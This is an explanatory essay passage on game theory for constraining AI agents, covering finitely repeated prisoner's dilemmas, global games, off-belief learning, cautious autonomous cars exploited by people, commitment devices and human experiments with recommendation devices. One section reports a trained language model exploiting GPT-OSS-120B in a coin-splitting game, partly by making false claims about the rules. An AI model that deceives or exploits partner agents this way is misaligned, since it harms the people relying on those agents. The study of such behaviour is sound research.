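Beliefs can also support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where two players who know each other to be selfish defect from the start. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player, Col, believes there is a small chance *r* that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Col's previous move. Otherwise, Row is selfish and can choose freely.

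If Row defects after Col has cooperated, Row must be free. Both players then know that their opponent is selfish, and they defect until the end. Until then, Col has good reason to cooperate while many rounds remain, because Col loses a little once if Row is free but gains in every remaining round if Row is bound. A free Row can foresee this, and so does better by imitating tit-for-tat than by taking a one-time gain and ending cooperation for good.

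Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on *r* but not on the length of the game. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, their formula implies that nobody defects while more than 6/*r* + 3 rounds remain, if we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium. If *r* is 10%, that is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the players cooperate in at least the first 937. If *r* is 1%, it is 603 rounds. These limits are much higher than they need to be. Even when Col is certain that Row is bound, the formula allows nine rounds with defection, although a selfish Col would defect only in the last.

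The result depends on which constraint Col thinks the other player might be under. If the constrained type always cooperated, Col could defect without losing anything later, and cooperation would unravel from the last round back to the first. It also unravels if the only doubt is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation. If both players have that doubt about each other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. A developer who wants a few constrained agents to improve the behavior of the rest should therefore bind them to reciprocate rather than to always cooperate.

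Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and report that it predicted play well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is very nearly, but not quite, common knowledge.

### When a little doubt favors hare

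In other settings, a small doubt destroys cooperation. Suppose a shared stag is worth *x* to each hunter, and the other payoffs stay the same. Hunting stag is then better if the probability that the partner does too is above 3/*x*, which is 0.6 when *x* is 5. Now suppose each hunter has only a private estimate of *x*, with a tiny error.

If *x* is below 3, hare is better even with a perfectly reliable partner, so a hunter with a low enough estimate chooses hare. A hunter whose estimate is just above 3 knows that its partner's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees a roughly even chance that the partner will hunt hare. At even odds, stag is better only if *x* is above 6, so this hunter chooses hare too. The same reasoning then applies to hunters with slightly higher estimates, step by step up to 6. When *x* is 5, both hunters choose hare and earn 2 each, although both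 are almost certain that hunting stag together would bring them 5.

This kind of game is called a global game. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) prove the result for games with two players and two actions. As the errors shrink toward zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In games like the stag hunt, this means each player chooses roughly the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024). In the stag hunt with a stag worth 5, the best reply is to hunt hare.

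A belief restriction can break the chain. Suppose hunters must assign a probability of at least 0.7 to their partner hunting stag whenever their own estimate of *x* is above 4.5. They then hunt stag at 5. Hunters with estimates barely above 4.5 are too optimistic, since a partner's estimate may fall just below 4.5, but such cases are rare if the errors are small. A developer can also change the payoffs. For example, an escrow that raised a lone stag hunter's payoff slightly above 0 would make stag the risk-dominant choice.

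Agents' attitudes to risk can also affect which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that when agents learn with some noise, strong risk aversion favors the equilibrium with the best worst case and risk-seeking favors the one with the highest payoff. A developer who makes agents cautious for safety's sake could therefore push them toward hare without restricting any action or belief. These results don't show whether language models reason in these ways. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies language-model agents in stag hunts, uses global games as a reference point but notes that the theory doesn't establish how such agents form beliefs.

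### Learning without private codes

Reinforcement learning researchers have restricted beliefs for a different purpose, to help agents work with partners they haven't trained with. Agents that train only with copies of themselves often develop private codes. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which works well within the pair but confuses other players.

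Hu, Lerer and colleagues (*Off-Belief Learning*, 2021) trained agents to assume that all past moves had been random but that everyone would play well from then on. A random player's hints still convey facts, since a card described as blue is blue, but they carry no hidden meaning. The agents therefore have no codes to learn, though they can choose moves that reveal useful facts to a partner.

A toy game shows the trade-off. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Agents trained with copies of themselves used the bulb and earned 10 points. When paired with agents from other training runs, they earned 10 in about half of the pairings and lost 10 in the rest, because the runs had settled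 on opposite meanings for the bulb. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in Hanabi. They also repeated the training in levels, with agents at each level assuming that past moves came from agents one level below. Conventions then return in a fixed order, so separate runs arrive at nearly the same ones.

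| Training method | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs | Score with an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, an earlier self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The comparison isn't exact because the earlier agents used a different network, but that difference could hardly explain an 18-point gap with unfamiliar partners. At level 1, the restriction lowers scores by about three points when agents play with copies of themselves. By level 4, it no longer lowers them.

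In Hanabi, all players share one score, so no player has a reason to exploit a partner. Off-belief learning also doesn't choose between equilibria when players each move once, at the same time. Hu and colleagues suggest treating such moves as sequential, with the second player assuming that the first chose at random. In the stag hunt, this assumption leads hunters who care about their combined payoff to hunt stag, because against a random partner that payoff averages 6 for stag and 3 for hare. If each hunter cares only about its own payoff, hare is the better choice under the same assumption.

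### When the imposed belief is false

Off-belief learning has agents assume that their partner's past moves were random, which its designers know is false. This helps because it makes agents ignore signals they might misread. A false belief about what a partner will do next is more dangerous. Suppose a hunter must believe that its partner will hunt stag at least 70% of the time, so it hunts stag too. Whenever it meets a hare hunter, it earns −1 and the hare hunter earns 3. If only 40% of its partners hunt stag, it averages 1.4, while a hunter free to choose hare would average 2.4.

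One remedy is to let the agent learn from experience, but then the restriction wears off. Suppose the developer has the agent start with a 70% estimate that its partner will hunt stag, and gives that estimate the weight of ten earlier hunts, in seven of which the partner hunted stag. After two hunts with a partner who hunts hare, the estimate falls to 7/12, or 58%, and the agent switches to hare, having lost 6 points compared with hunting hare from the start. If the starting estimate has the weight of a hundred hunts, the agent switches only after 17 such hunts and loses 51 points. The slower learner is easier to exploit, but it can also keep cooperating with a good partner who occasionally makes mistakes. In Chicken, the restriction wears off when the other player cooperates, because pessimistic drivers who can learn will notice that the other driver always swerves and will start to drive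 on.

A false belief can support cooperation even after the player who was supposed to hold it has learned the truth. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Row is free to play any strategy and Col knows it, but Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Col, and Col plays along because it benefits from cooperation. Cooperation fails only when it becomes common knowledge that Row is free. A public announcement that an agent has no built-in tendency to reciprocate could therefore undermine cooperation even if every other agent had already discovered this.

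### How agents could find out

An agent can't see what another agent assumes. It can watch how the other behaves, as the newcomers in the orchard did, but that takes time, and early mistakes can do serious harm. It could also look at what the other is preparing to do.

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) adds a scouting step to the stag hunt. Both hunters choose their equipment, then each gets an imperfect look at what the other is carrying. If either hunter then calls off the hunt, both choose equipment again after a short delay. Otherwise, the hunt goes ahead.

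Suppose two hunters always hunt hare, except that one occasionally prepares for stag by mistake and goes through with it. The other can bring stag equipment every time and call off the hunt until it sees the same equipment on its partner. If the hunters lose little enough from delay and can see each other's equipment clearly enough, waiting for the partner's mistake pays more than settling for hare, so mutual hare hunting is no longer an equilibrium. Kuhle proves that as what they see becomes more precise and the loss from delay shrinks, these small mistakes lead them to hunt stag with a probability that approaches one in every equilibrium, even when hare is the risk-dominant choice.

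Waiting for the partner to make a mistake is worthwhile only if the loss from each delay is small relative to how often mistakes happen. Kuhle's model requires positive payoffs, and adding 2 to each payoff in the stag hunt makes a shared stag worth 7 and mutual hare hunting worth 4. If the view is perfect, each delay reduces the payoff by 1%, and the partner mistakenly prepares for stag 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 5.9, compared with 4.05 for always hunting hare. If the partner makes the mistake only 1% of the time, waiting is worth about 3.5 and always hunting hare is worth about 4.

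The two purchasing agents that can get a bulk discount only by ordering together could use the same procedure. Each would need to see the other's pending order and be able to cancel its own before paying. Kuhle shows that the right to cancel is essential, because if either player can force the plans through without losing any payoff, all the equilibria of the original game return, including the one in which both hunt hare.

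## What happens when only some agents are constrained, and who would accept it?

Developers can restrict their own agents, but usually not the agents that theirs will meet. Suppose a ban binds only one of two players in a game played once, and the other player knows about it:

| Game | What the ban forbids | Free player's best reply | Constrained player gets | Free player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
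| Stag hunt | Hare | Stag | 5 | 5 |
| Chicken | Driving on | Drive on | 3 | 9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting | Defect | 0 | 5 |

If only one player is banned from defecting, the other plays its best reply to cooperation. The ban therefore produces mutual cooperation only if that best reply is also to cooperate, as in the stag hunt. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the free player defects. The combined payoff still rises, from 10.8 in Chicken's mixed equilibrium to 12, and from 2 under mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma to 5. But the constrained player gets less than it would without the ban.

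In Chicken, the opposite ban, on swerving, would help the player it binds. A driver who visibly can't swerve gets a payoff of 9, because the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. But safety rules usually forbid dangerous actions such as driving straight, which is how a player wins Chicken.

The effect of a constraint also depends on whether others can tell which agents are constrained. Suppose drivers from a large population meet at random, half of them can't drive on, and the rest settle on a mixed equilibrium. If the constrained cars look like all the others, the free drivers drive on 80% of the time, up from 40% without the ban. The crash rate stays at 16% and everyone still averages 5.4. The free drivers completely offset the ban in this way until the constrained share passes 60%.

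If the constrained cars carry a visible mark, free drivers always drive on when they meet one and return to the old mix when they meet each other. Crashes fall to 4% of encounters. Free drivers average a payoff of 7.2 and constrained drivers 5, so the mark makes the roads safer but leaves constrained drivers worse off. In the stag hunt, a mark leaves nobody worse off. Without one, a free hunter who expects the other free hunters to choose hare will hunt stag only if the developer constrains more than 60% of the population, because a lone stag hunter gets −1 and a lone hare hunter gets 3.

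### Cautious cars

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this reasoning to crosswalks. Millard-Ball's summary of the article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law, so pedestrians can step out with impunity as long as it has room to brake. Cars might also cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

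Human drivers typically leave less room when they cut in front of automated cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo robotaxi with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of Waymos and 9.57 meters in front of human drivers, and most of the difference remained when the vehicles were traveling at similar speeds. But only 9.1% of the gaps in front of Waymos were under 5 meters, compared with 14.4% of those in front of human drivers.

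The drivers may be exploiting the Waymo's caution, or they may correctly judge that a shorter gap is safe in front of a car that brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues think the higher relative speed of the cars cutting in points to exploitation, but it fits both explanations equally well, because a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, which makes a short gap safer.

Experiments with money provide clearer evidence of exploitation. NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy* summarizes nine of them, in which people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but exploited them more. But *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that while people in the United States cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, people in Japan treated both alike. The Americans felt bad about exploiting humans but not about exploiting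 machines.

One remedy is a car that sometimes does not yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. As the vehicle and pedestrian approached each other, the vehicle repeatedly selected full speed or half speed at random. It became more likely to slow down as the distance shrank, but was never certain to. The pedestrians yielded more often as they got closer, much as the model predicts.

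The test had to be low-risk, so the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second and a passenger could stop it at any moment. The passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard, so they were exploiting the one constraint that remained.

Waymo has also made its cars less deferential. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". A product director at Waymo told her that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymos used to let the other driver go whenever two cars reached a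 four-way stop together, but are now more likely to go first if they arrive first.

Customers seem to have cared about this too. One regular rider told Bindley that she avoided taking Waymos downtown until they became more agile. This is only one person's account, but it fits Millard-Ball's finding, which UC Santa Cruz reported, that the cars' strategic disadvantage may slow their adoption. Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure includes miles driven before the cars became more assertive, so it can't show whether the change has made them less safe.

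### Agents that always cooperate and agents that reciprocate

A language model that tends to cooperate whatever its partner does is in much the same position as a cautious car. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when another agent trains against such a model. In each round of the game, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

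The agents do best if they are honest about their hands and the one who values the coins more takes all of them. Each then averages 50 per round, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. GPT-OSS-120B lost partly because it accepted the false claim, which the small model sometimes made, that scissors beat rock, and partly because it didn't retaliate.

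They then trained new agents against a fixed model that they had taught to reciprocate. Their training method encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent itself has recently been doing well, and discourages this when it has been doing badly. Against this model, the new agents learned to cooperate. Other pairings show how much reciprocity protects an agent:

| Type of agent | Average with its own kind | Average against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earns |
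|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize the pair's total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained to reciprocate | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Reciprocity also changes which strategy earns the partner more. Greedy partners earned slightly more than cooperative ones against an agent trained to maximize the total (50.6 versus 49.9), but less against a reciprocating agent (30.0 versus 37.1). The training isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model family failed.

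An unconditional constraint requires an agent to cooperate whatever others do, while a conditional one requires it to cooperate only with those who cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish partner always defects against an unconditional cooperator. It cooperates with an agent playing grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, if the partner's discount factor is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving and recovers better from mistakes, but it requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, because a less patient partner would gain by alternating between defecting for 5 and cooperating for 0.

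A conditional constraint leaves the agent free to defect, which a safety rule may not allow, depending on what defecting involves. An agent that shares spare computing time can safely stop sharing with an agent that never shares in return, but few developers would let it delete the other agent's jobs in retaliation. A sensible compromise is to forbid harm unconditionally and make only the help conditional.

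### Who would volunteer?

Suppose that before playing, each player announces whether it accepts a ban on its own defection. If neither accepts, assume they both hunt hare in the stag hunt, play the mixed equilibrium in Chicken, and both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Both accept | Neither accepts | Only one accepts: it gets | Only one accepts: the other gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 each | 2 each | 5 | 5 |
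| Chicken | 7 each | 5.4 each | 3 | 9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | 0 | 5 |

In the stag hunt, an agent should volunteer to be constrained, since accepting guarantees it a payoff of 5. In the other two games, refusing is better whatever the other player does. In chicken, deciding whether to accept a ban on driving straight is a prisoner's dilemma, even though chicken itself is not. A carmaker therefore has a reason not to accept the ban first, even if it would be happy for every car to yield.

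Players may be more willing to give up some actions if they can keep one to use as a threat. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) describes work by Renou (2009) and by Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) in which players can freely restrict their own actions before a game. Players often prefer to keep more than one action so they can threaten anyone who deviates.

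For example, suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma with the harmful action H publicly give up defecting but keep cooperation and H. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium at 3 each, since switching to H earns 0. If one player keeps the option to defect, both can respond by playing H, which is an equilibrium that gives them −2 each. Knowing this, both players give up defection voluntarily, even though they play only once. If they also gave up H, each would do better to keep defection and earn 5. But a player who gave up defection would rather cooperate and get 0 than carry out the threat of H and get −2. The threat therefore works only if both players expect H when one refuses to give up defection.

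### When partial commitment backfires

Bizzotto and colleagues show that a limited power to commit can be worse than none. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. If they choose simultaneously, each produces about 0.45 and earns 0.124. A leader that could commit to an exact amount would earn 0.4.

Now suppose the leader must first choose between two sets of outputs. One runs from 1/8 to 1/3, and the other contains everything below or above that range. The second set includes the usual 0.45, but if the leader chooses it, the rival may expect an output of only 1/8 and produce a lot. The leader's best permitted reply is then 1/8, which earns it about 0.02. To avoid this, the leader chooses the first set, produces 1/3 and earns 0.08.

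The trap arises only if the leader must choose one of the sets. A leader that can decline to commit always gets at least its lowest equilibrium payoff from the game without commitment. The same is true if the sets are unbroken ranges that don't overlap, such as ordinary spending tiers. A developer who offers a menu of restricted modes can therefore avoid the problem by using such tiers or including an unrestricted mode.

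In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In his model, others can see which group the leader's action belongs to but can't distinguish between actions in the same group. For example, an audit log might show that an agent made a purchase but not how hard it bargained. The leader can build a reputation for how often it uses each group, but within a group it will choose whichever action suits it best.

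If the other players can't tell any of the leader's actions apart, the leader has no power to commit. Even with a mediator that sends signals, it can get at most its best correlated equilibrium. The leader can commit fully if every action is distinguishable. In one four-action example, the leader gets 2 with no commitment, 3.5 when others can tell only which of two pairs its action belongs to, and 6.5 with full commitment. In randomly generated games, most of the benefit came from going from one group of indistinguishable actions to two. But Conitzer also constructs games in which the leader gains almost nothing until every action is distinguishable.

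More commitment never hurts the leader in Conitzer's model because he assumes the players reach the best available equilibrium for the leader. The leader in the production example does badly because its rival may expect an equilibrium that is worse for the leader. Both results concern the leader's payoff rather than the group's. In Chicken, for example, a leader with full commitment would promise to drive on.

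### Small steps

Agents can also commit to payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, each still gets 3, but if only one cooperates, each now gets 2.5. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other does.

Such promises can lower the total payoff when their size is unlimited. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a version of Chicken in which the total is highest when the first driver yields and the second drives on, with payoffs of 1 and 2. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if that happens. Yielding would then leave the first driver owing 20 if the second drives on, so the first driver will drive on and the second has to yield. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets 0 instead of 2, and no payment is made.

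Geffner and colleagues propose that players make promises in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. If anyone tries to gain an advantage, the others stop and return to an equilibrium that the step was too small to destroy. With minor exceptions, this process can achieve the highest possible total payoff whenever some way of dividing it leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players won't necessarily reach this outcome.

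They compare the process to Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games, in which players gradually give up actions. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma could take turns lowering their maximum allowed probability of defecting by one percentage point. Each cut lowers an agent's own payoff by at most 0.02, and a matching cut by its partner raises it by at least 0.03, so an agent loses very little if its partner stops matching. But neither agent gains by making a cut it knows will be the last. If the schedule is fixed, the agents may therefore refuse the last cut, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

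### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A simpler solution is a ban that takes effect only if both players accept it. In Chicken, a driver who accepts then gets 7 if the other driver also accepts and 5.4 otherwise, while a driver who refuses always gets 5.4, so neither risks anything by accepting first. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) prove in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that voluntary conditional commitments can support any feasible payoffs in a two-player game that give each player at least its minmax payoff. As with repeated games, these include poor outcomes as well as good ones.

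Computer programs could make such commitments by reading each other's code. Tennenholtz introduced this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads the other's before it acts. Suppose both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". They both cooperate and earn 3, even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects.

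This program is brittle, because one extra space in the code would make it defect against a cooperative partner. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a more flexible program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act toward it and copies that action. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. With the payoffs used here, nobody gains by submitting a different program if the probability of cooperating outright is at most one third.

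Making the commitment believable is the harder problem. Each agent must know that the code it reads is the code that will run, and reading a language model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on a pair that cooperates.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Owners who can't agree on how their agents should play may still agree to make the worst outcomes less bad. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every owner at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played the original game.

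For example, suppose two companies' cars play Chicken, and the companies can install linked emergency brakes that turn a crash into an abrupt stop worth 1 to each instead of 0. If the cars take the new payoff into account, each drives on half the time in the new mixed equilibrium, up from 40%, and each company's average payoff falls from 5.4 to 5.

The companies can avoid this by instructing the cars to choose as if a crash were still worth 0. The cars then make the same choices as before, but 16% of encounters end in an abrupt stop instead of a crash, which raises the average to 5.56. This works whether or not the cars play the mixed equilibrium, so neither company has to predict how they will play.

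But each company has a reason to cheat. If the other company's cars still swerve 60% of the time, a car that always drives on gets 5.8 on average. The companies therefore need a way to verify each other's instructions. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt if some favor one side.

The guarantee also assumes that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Language models may not do this. Piche and colleagues observed that their models' behavior could depend on the format required for stating an action. Even if the assumption holds, the agreement only reduces the damage when the cars fail to coordinate and meet head-on, which still happens as often as before.

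## What do experiments with people show?

Game theory predicts that players will follow a signal when each gains by following it, and that a ban will help or hurt depending on which equilibrium it removes. Experiments with people support only part of this. Where people depart from the theory, whether AI agents would do the same may depend on the reason. AI agents might also doubt that a partner will cooperate, but they may have no equivalent of resentment at being controlled.

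### Private recommendations in Chicken

Duffy and Feltovich had 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, play Chicken for money with the same payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 0. They played in groups of 12 for 40 rounds, against changing opponents they couldn't identify, so nobody could build up a reputation. In half the rounds, a computer drew a pair of actions from a distribution that everyone knew and privately recommended one action to each player. Some groups had these rounds first and others last. The actions had neutral names, and the players took a quiz to check that they knew they could ignore the recommendations.

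Each group used one of the four devices described earlier: the coin toss, Aumann's device, the bad device that sometimes recommends a crash, or the device that recommends mutual swerving 80% of the time. All but the last are correlated equilibria.

Players who ignore a device will sometimes match its recommendations by chance. The table's third column shows how often they would match if they played the mixed equilibrium.

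| Device | Recommendations followed | Expected by chance | Crashes | Average payoff | Payoff if all obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 | – |
| Aumann's device | 73% | 53% | 14.0% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| Coin toss | 67% | 50% | 11.3% | 5.65 | 6 |
| Bad device | 54% | 48% | 19.2% | 5.18 | 4.8 |
| Mostly mutual swerving | 60% | 58% | 16.9% | 5.35 | 6.8 |

People followed Aumann's device and the coin toss far more often than chance would predict. The device that mostly recommended mutual swerving made no statistically significant difference to the pattern of outcomes, and by the last five rounds people followed only 51% of its recommendations. They learned to ignore it, as the inequalities for correlated equilibrium predict. If they had been trying to please the experimenters, or choosing whatever promised the highest payoff for both, they would have followed this device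 most.

The effect on earnings was much weaker. Average payoffs did not differ significantly among the four devices. Duffy and Feltovich attribute this partly to the small differences in predicted payoffs and partly to their cautious statistical tests, which compared whole sessions, with only four sessions per device. Another reason is that the devices work fully only when both players obey, and players were free not to. Both obeyed in just 53% of pairs with Aumann's device and 45% with the coin toss. If everyone had obeyed the coin toss, nobody would have crashed, but crashes fell only from 15.9% to 11.3%.

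### How much trust a device needs

Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is particularly hard to get people to follow a device that leaves them worse off than the ordinary equilibria would. People may dislike such a device, but following it also requires more trust that the other person will follow it too. A driver does better by driving on if she expects the other driver to drive on less than 40% of the time.

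With the coin toss or Aumann's device, a driver told to drive on knows that the other was told to swerve. The other will drive on with probability 1 − *f*, so obeying is worthwhile if *f* is above 0.6. With the bad device, there is a one-in-three chance that the other driver was also told to drive on. The other then drives on with probability *f*/3 + 2(1 − *f*)/3, which is below 40% only if *f* is above 0.8.

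In the experiment, people using the bad device followed 48% of recommendations to drive on and 63% of recommendations to swerve. A driver told to drive on therefore faced an opponent who would drive on about 40.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate at which driving on and swerving pay the same. This fits the finding that following a recommendation to drive on made no clear difference to earnings with this device. With Aumann's device and the coin toss, people who followed more recommendations tended to choose better replies to their opponents' actions.

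A device can therefore satisfy the inequalities and still fail because players doubt one another. Before relying on a signal, a developer can calculate how much doubt it can withstand, and should prefer one that can withstand a lot, even if a less robust signal would yield slightly higher payoffs.

### Doubt about the partner

Cason and Sharma (2007) tested why people disobey a device whose recommendations would benefit them. They used a version of Chicken with different payoffs and a device that recommended mutual yielding 25% of the time and each of the two unequal outcomes 37.5% of the time. According to Duffy and Feltovich, people followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. Participants earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff, though less than they could have if everyone had followed every recommendation.

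A player told to yield might refuse because she doubts that the other player will obey, in which case yielding may not be her best reply. She might also refuse even if she trusts the other player, because she objects to earning less than they do. Economists would call this second reason a social preference, because it concerns someone else's payoff as well as her own.

To find out which reason mattered, Cason and Sharma had people play against computer programs that always followed recommendations. People then followed the device more often. But replacing a person with a program removes both the doubt about what the other player will do and anyone whose earnings the player might care about. So in another condition, a real person received whatever the program earned. Players could still resent or care about that person's earnings, but they knew what the program would do. They still followed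 the device, which suggests that doubt was the main obstacle.

People generally play more selfishly and more rationally against computers than against other people. This tendency could also have raised compliance, since following the device is the selfish choice when the partner obeys it. The condition with a human recipient makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the player still faced a machine.

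For AI agents, the result suggests that a known constraint on one agent can change what an unconstrained partner does. With the coin toss, a driver told to drive on gains 5*f* − 3 by obeying when the other driver obeys with probability *f*. If the other driver obeys 73% of the time, the gain is 0.65. If the other is a car known always to obey, the gain is 2, so even a driver who cares only about its own payoff has more reason to follow the signal.

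But this works only if the constrained agent follows a pattern that its partner also wants to follow. Other drivers would exploit a car known to obey the device that mostly recommends mutual swerving. Whether a developer should announce its agent's constraints therefore depends on the partner's best reply.

People who can talk to each other may not need anyone to provide a device to coordinate their choices. Duffy and Feltovich describe a three-player experiment by Moreno and Wooders in which each player chose heads or tails. Two players each earned 1 if all three choices matched and lost 1 otherwise, while the third lost 2 on a match and gained 2 otherwise. If everyone randomizes separately, all three choices match a quarter of the time, and the first two players lose 0.5 each on average. If those two privately agree on the same random choice, they match the third player half the time and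 break even, at the third player's expense. When people could send private messages before playing, the first two players' choices became highly correlated.

### Recommendations that serve the group

Recommendations may do worse when players know little about their own payoffs. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) ran an online experiment with 2,600 people who were uncertain how much they would gain from different actions. Their policy gave people a recommendation designed to maximize the group's welfare instead of full information. The recommendations did no better than full information, even when individual and group interests coincided, because people didn't follow them often enough. People followed them even less when those interests clashed.

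Aumann's device also depends on withholding information, so people have to trust a recommendation without seeing the reason for it. This might be easier for an AI agent that can calculate expected payoffs, as long as it accepts the designer's account of how the recommendations are generated.

Designers make mistakes too. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual experiment by asking people to design recommendation devices for computer players, which followed a recommendation only if it served their own interests. Designers earned money only if the players would follow every recommendation, and they earned more when the worse-off player's expected payoff was higher. The designers had five attempts at each of five games, including two versions of Chicken.

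The two easiest games were Battle of the Sexes and Matching Pennies. In the first, two players want to choose the same thing but disagree about which, so a coin toss is ideal. In the second, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

| Game | Found the best fair device |
|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 79% |
| Matching Pennies | 73% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37% |
| Chicken, two versions | 18% and 30% |

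In Chicken, more than nine in ten designers found a device that the computer players would obey, but most of these devices were not the best available. Designers generally recommended mutual swerving less often than they could have. In the prisoner's dilemma, no device can induce selfish players to cooperate, yet many designers still recommended mutual cooperation too often in their last attempt.

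These designers knew the players were selfish programs, and the designers had nothing to gain from a device the programs would not follow. Anufriev and colleagues suggest that people struggle to separate their own cooperative outlook from the incentives of the players. A developer could easily make the same mistake by giving AI agents the rule "both agents should cooperate" and assuming that the sensible outcome will also be stable. The mistake is easy to catch if the developer works out each agent's best reply to a partner that follows the rule.

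### A public message that favors one side

In McAdams and Nadler's Chicken experiments, even a randomly chosen message tended to produce the equilibrium it highlighted. In another condition, a participant acting as a third party delivered the message. McAdams and Nadler report that this was significantly more effective than the random process only if that participant had earned the role on merit.

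The result with the speaker chosen on merit shows that legitimacy can strengthen a focal point's influence. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler then ran two experiments that held sanctions and legitimacy constant to test whether a law can influence behavior simply by making one outcome salient.

A message that both players can see may also reduce the doubt that Cason and Sharma's players had, because both players then know who is supposed to yield.

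The effect of the random message requires only that the agents notice the same message and expect each other to act on it, which a developer can arrange through training or a shared protocol. It doesn't depend on respect for a speaker who earned the role, and software has no obvious reason to have such respect.

### Price ceilings and credit cards

A limit can become a focal point even if the people who set it didn't intend that. For example, a legal price ceiling is meant to protect customers by capping what sellers can charge. A ceiling above the competitive price leaves sellers free to compete, but it may also give them an obvious price to settle on if they are trying to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, a practice known as tacit collusion.

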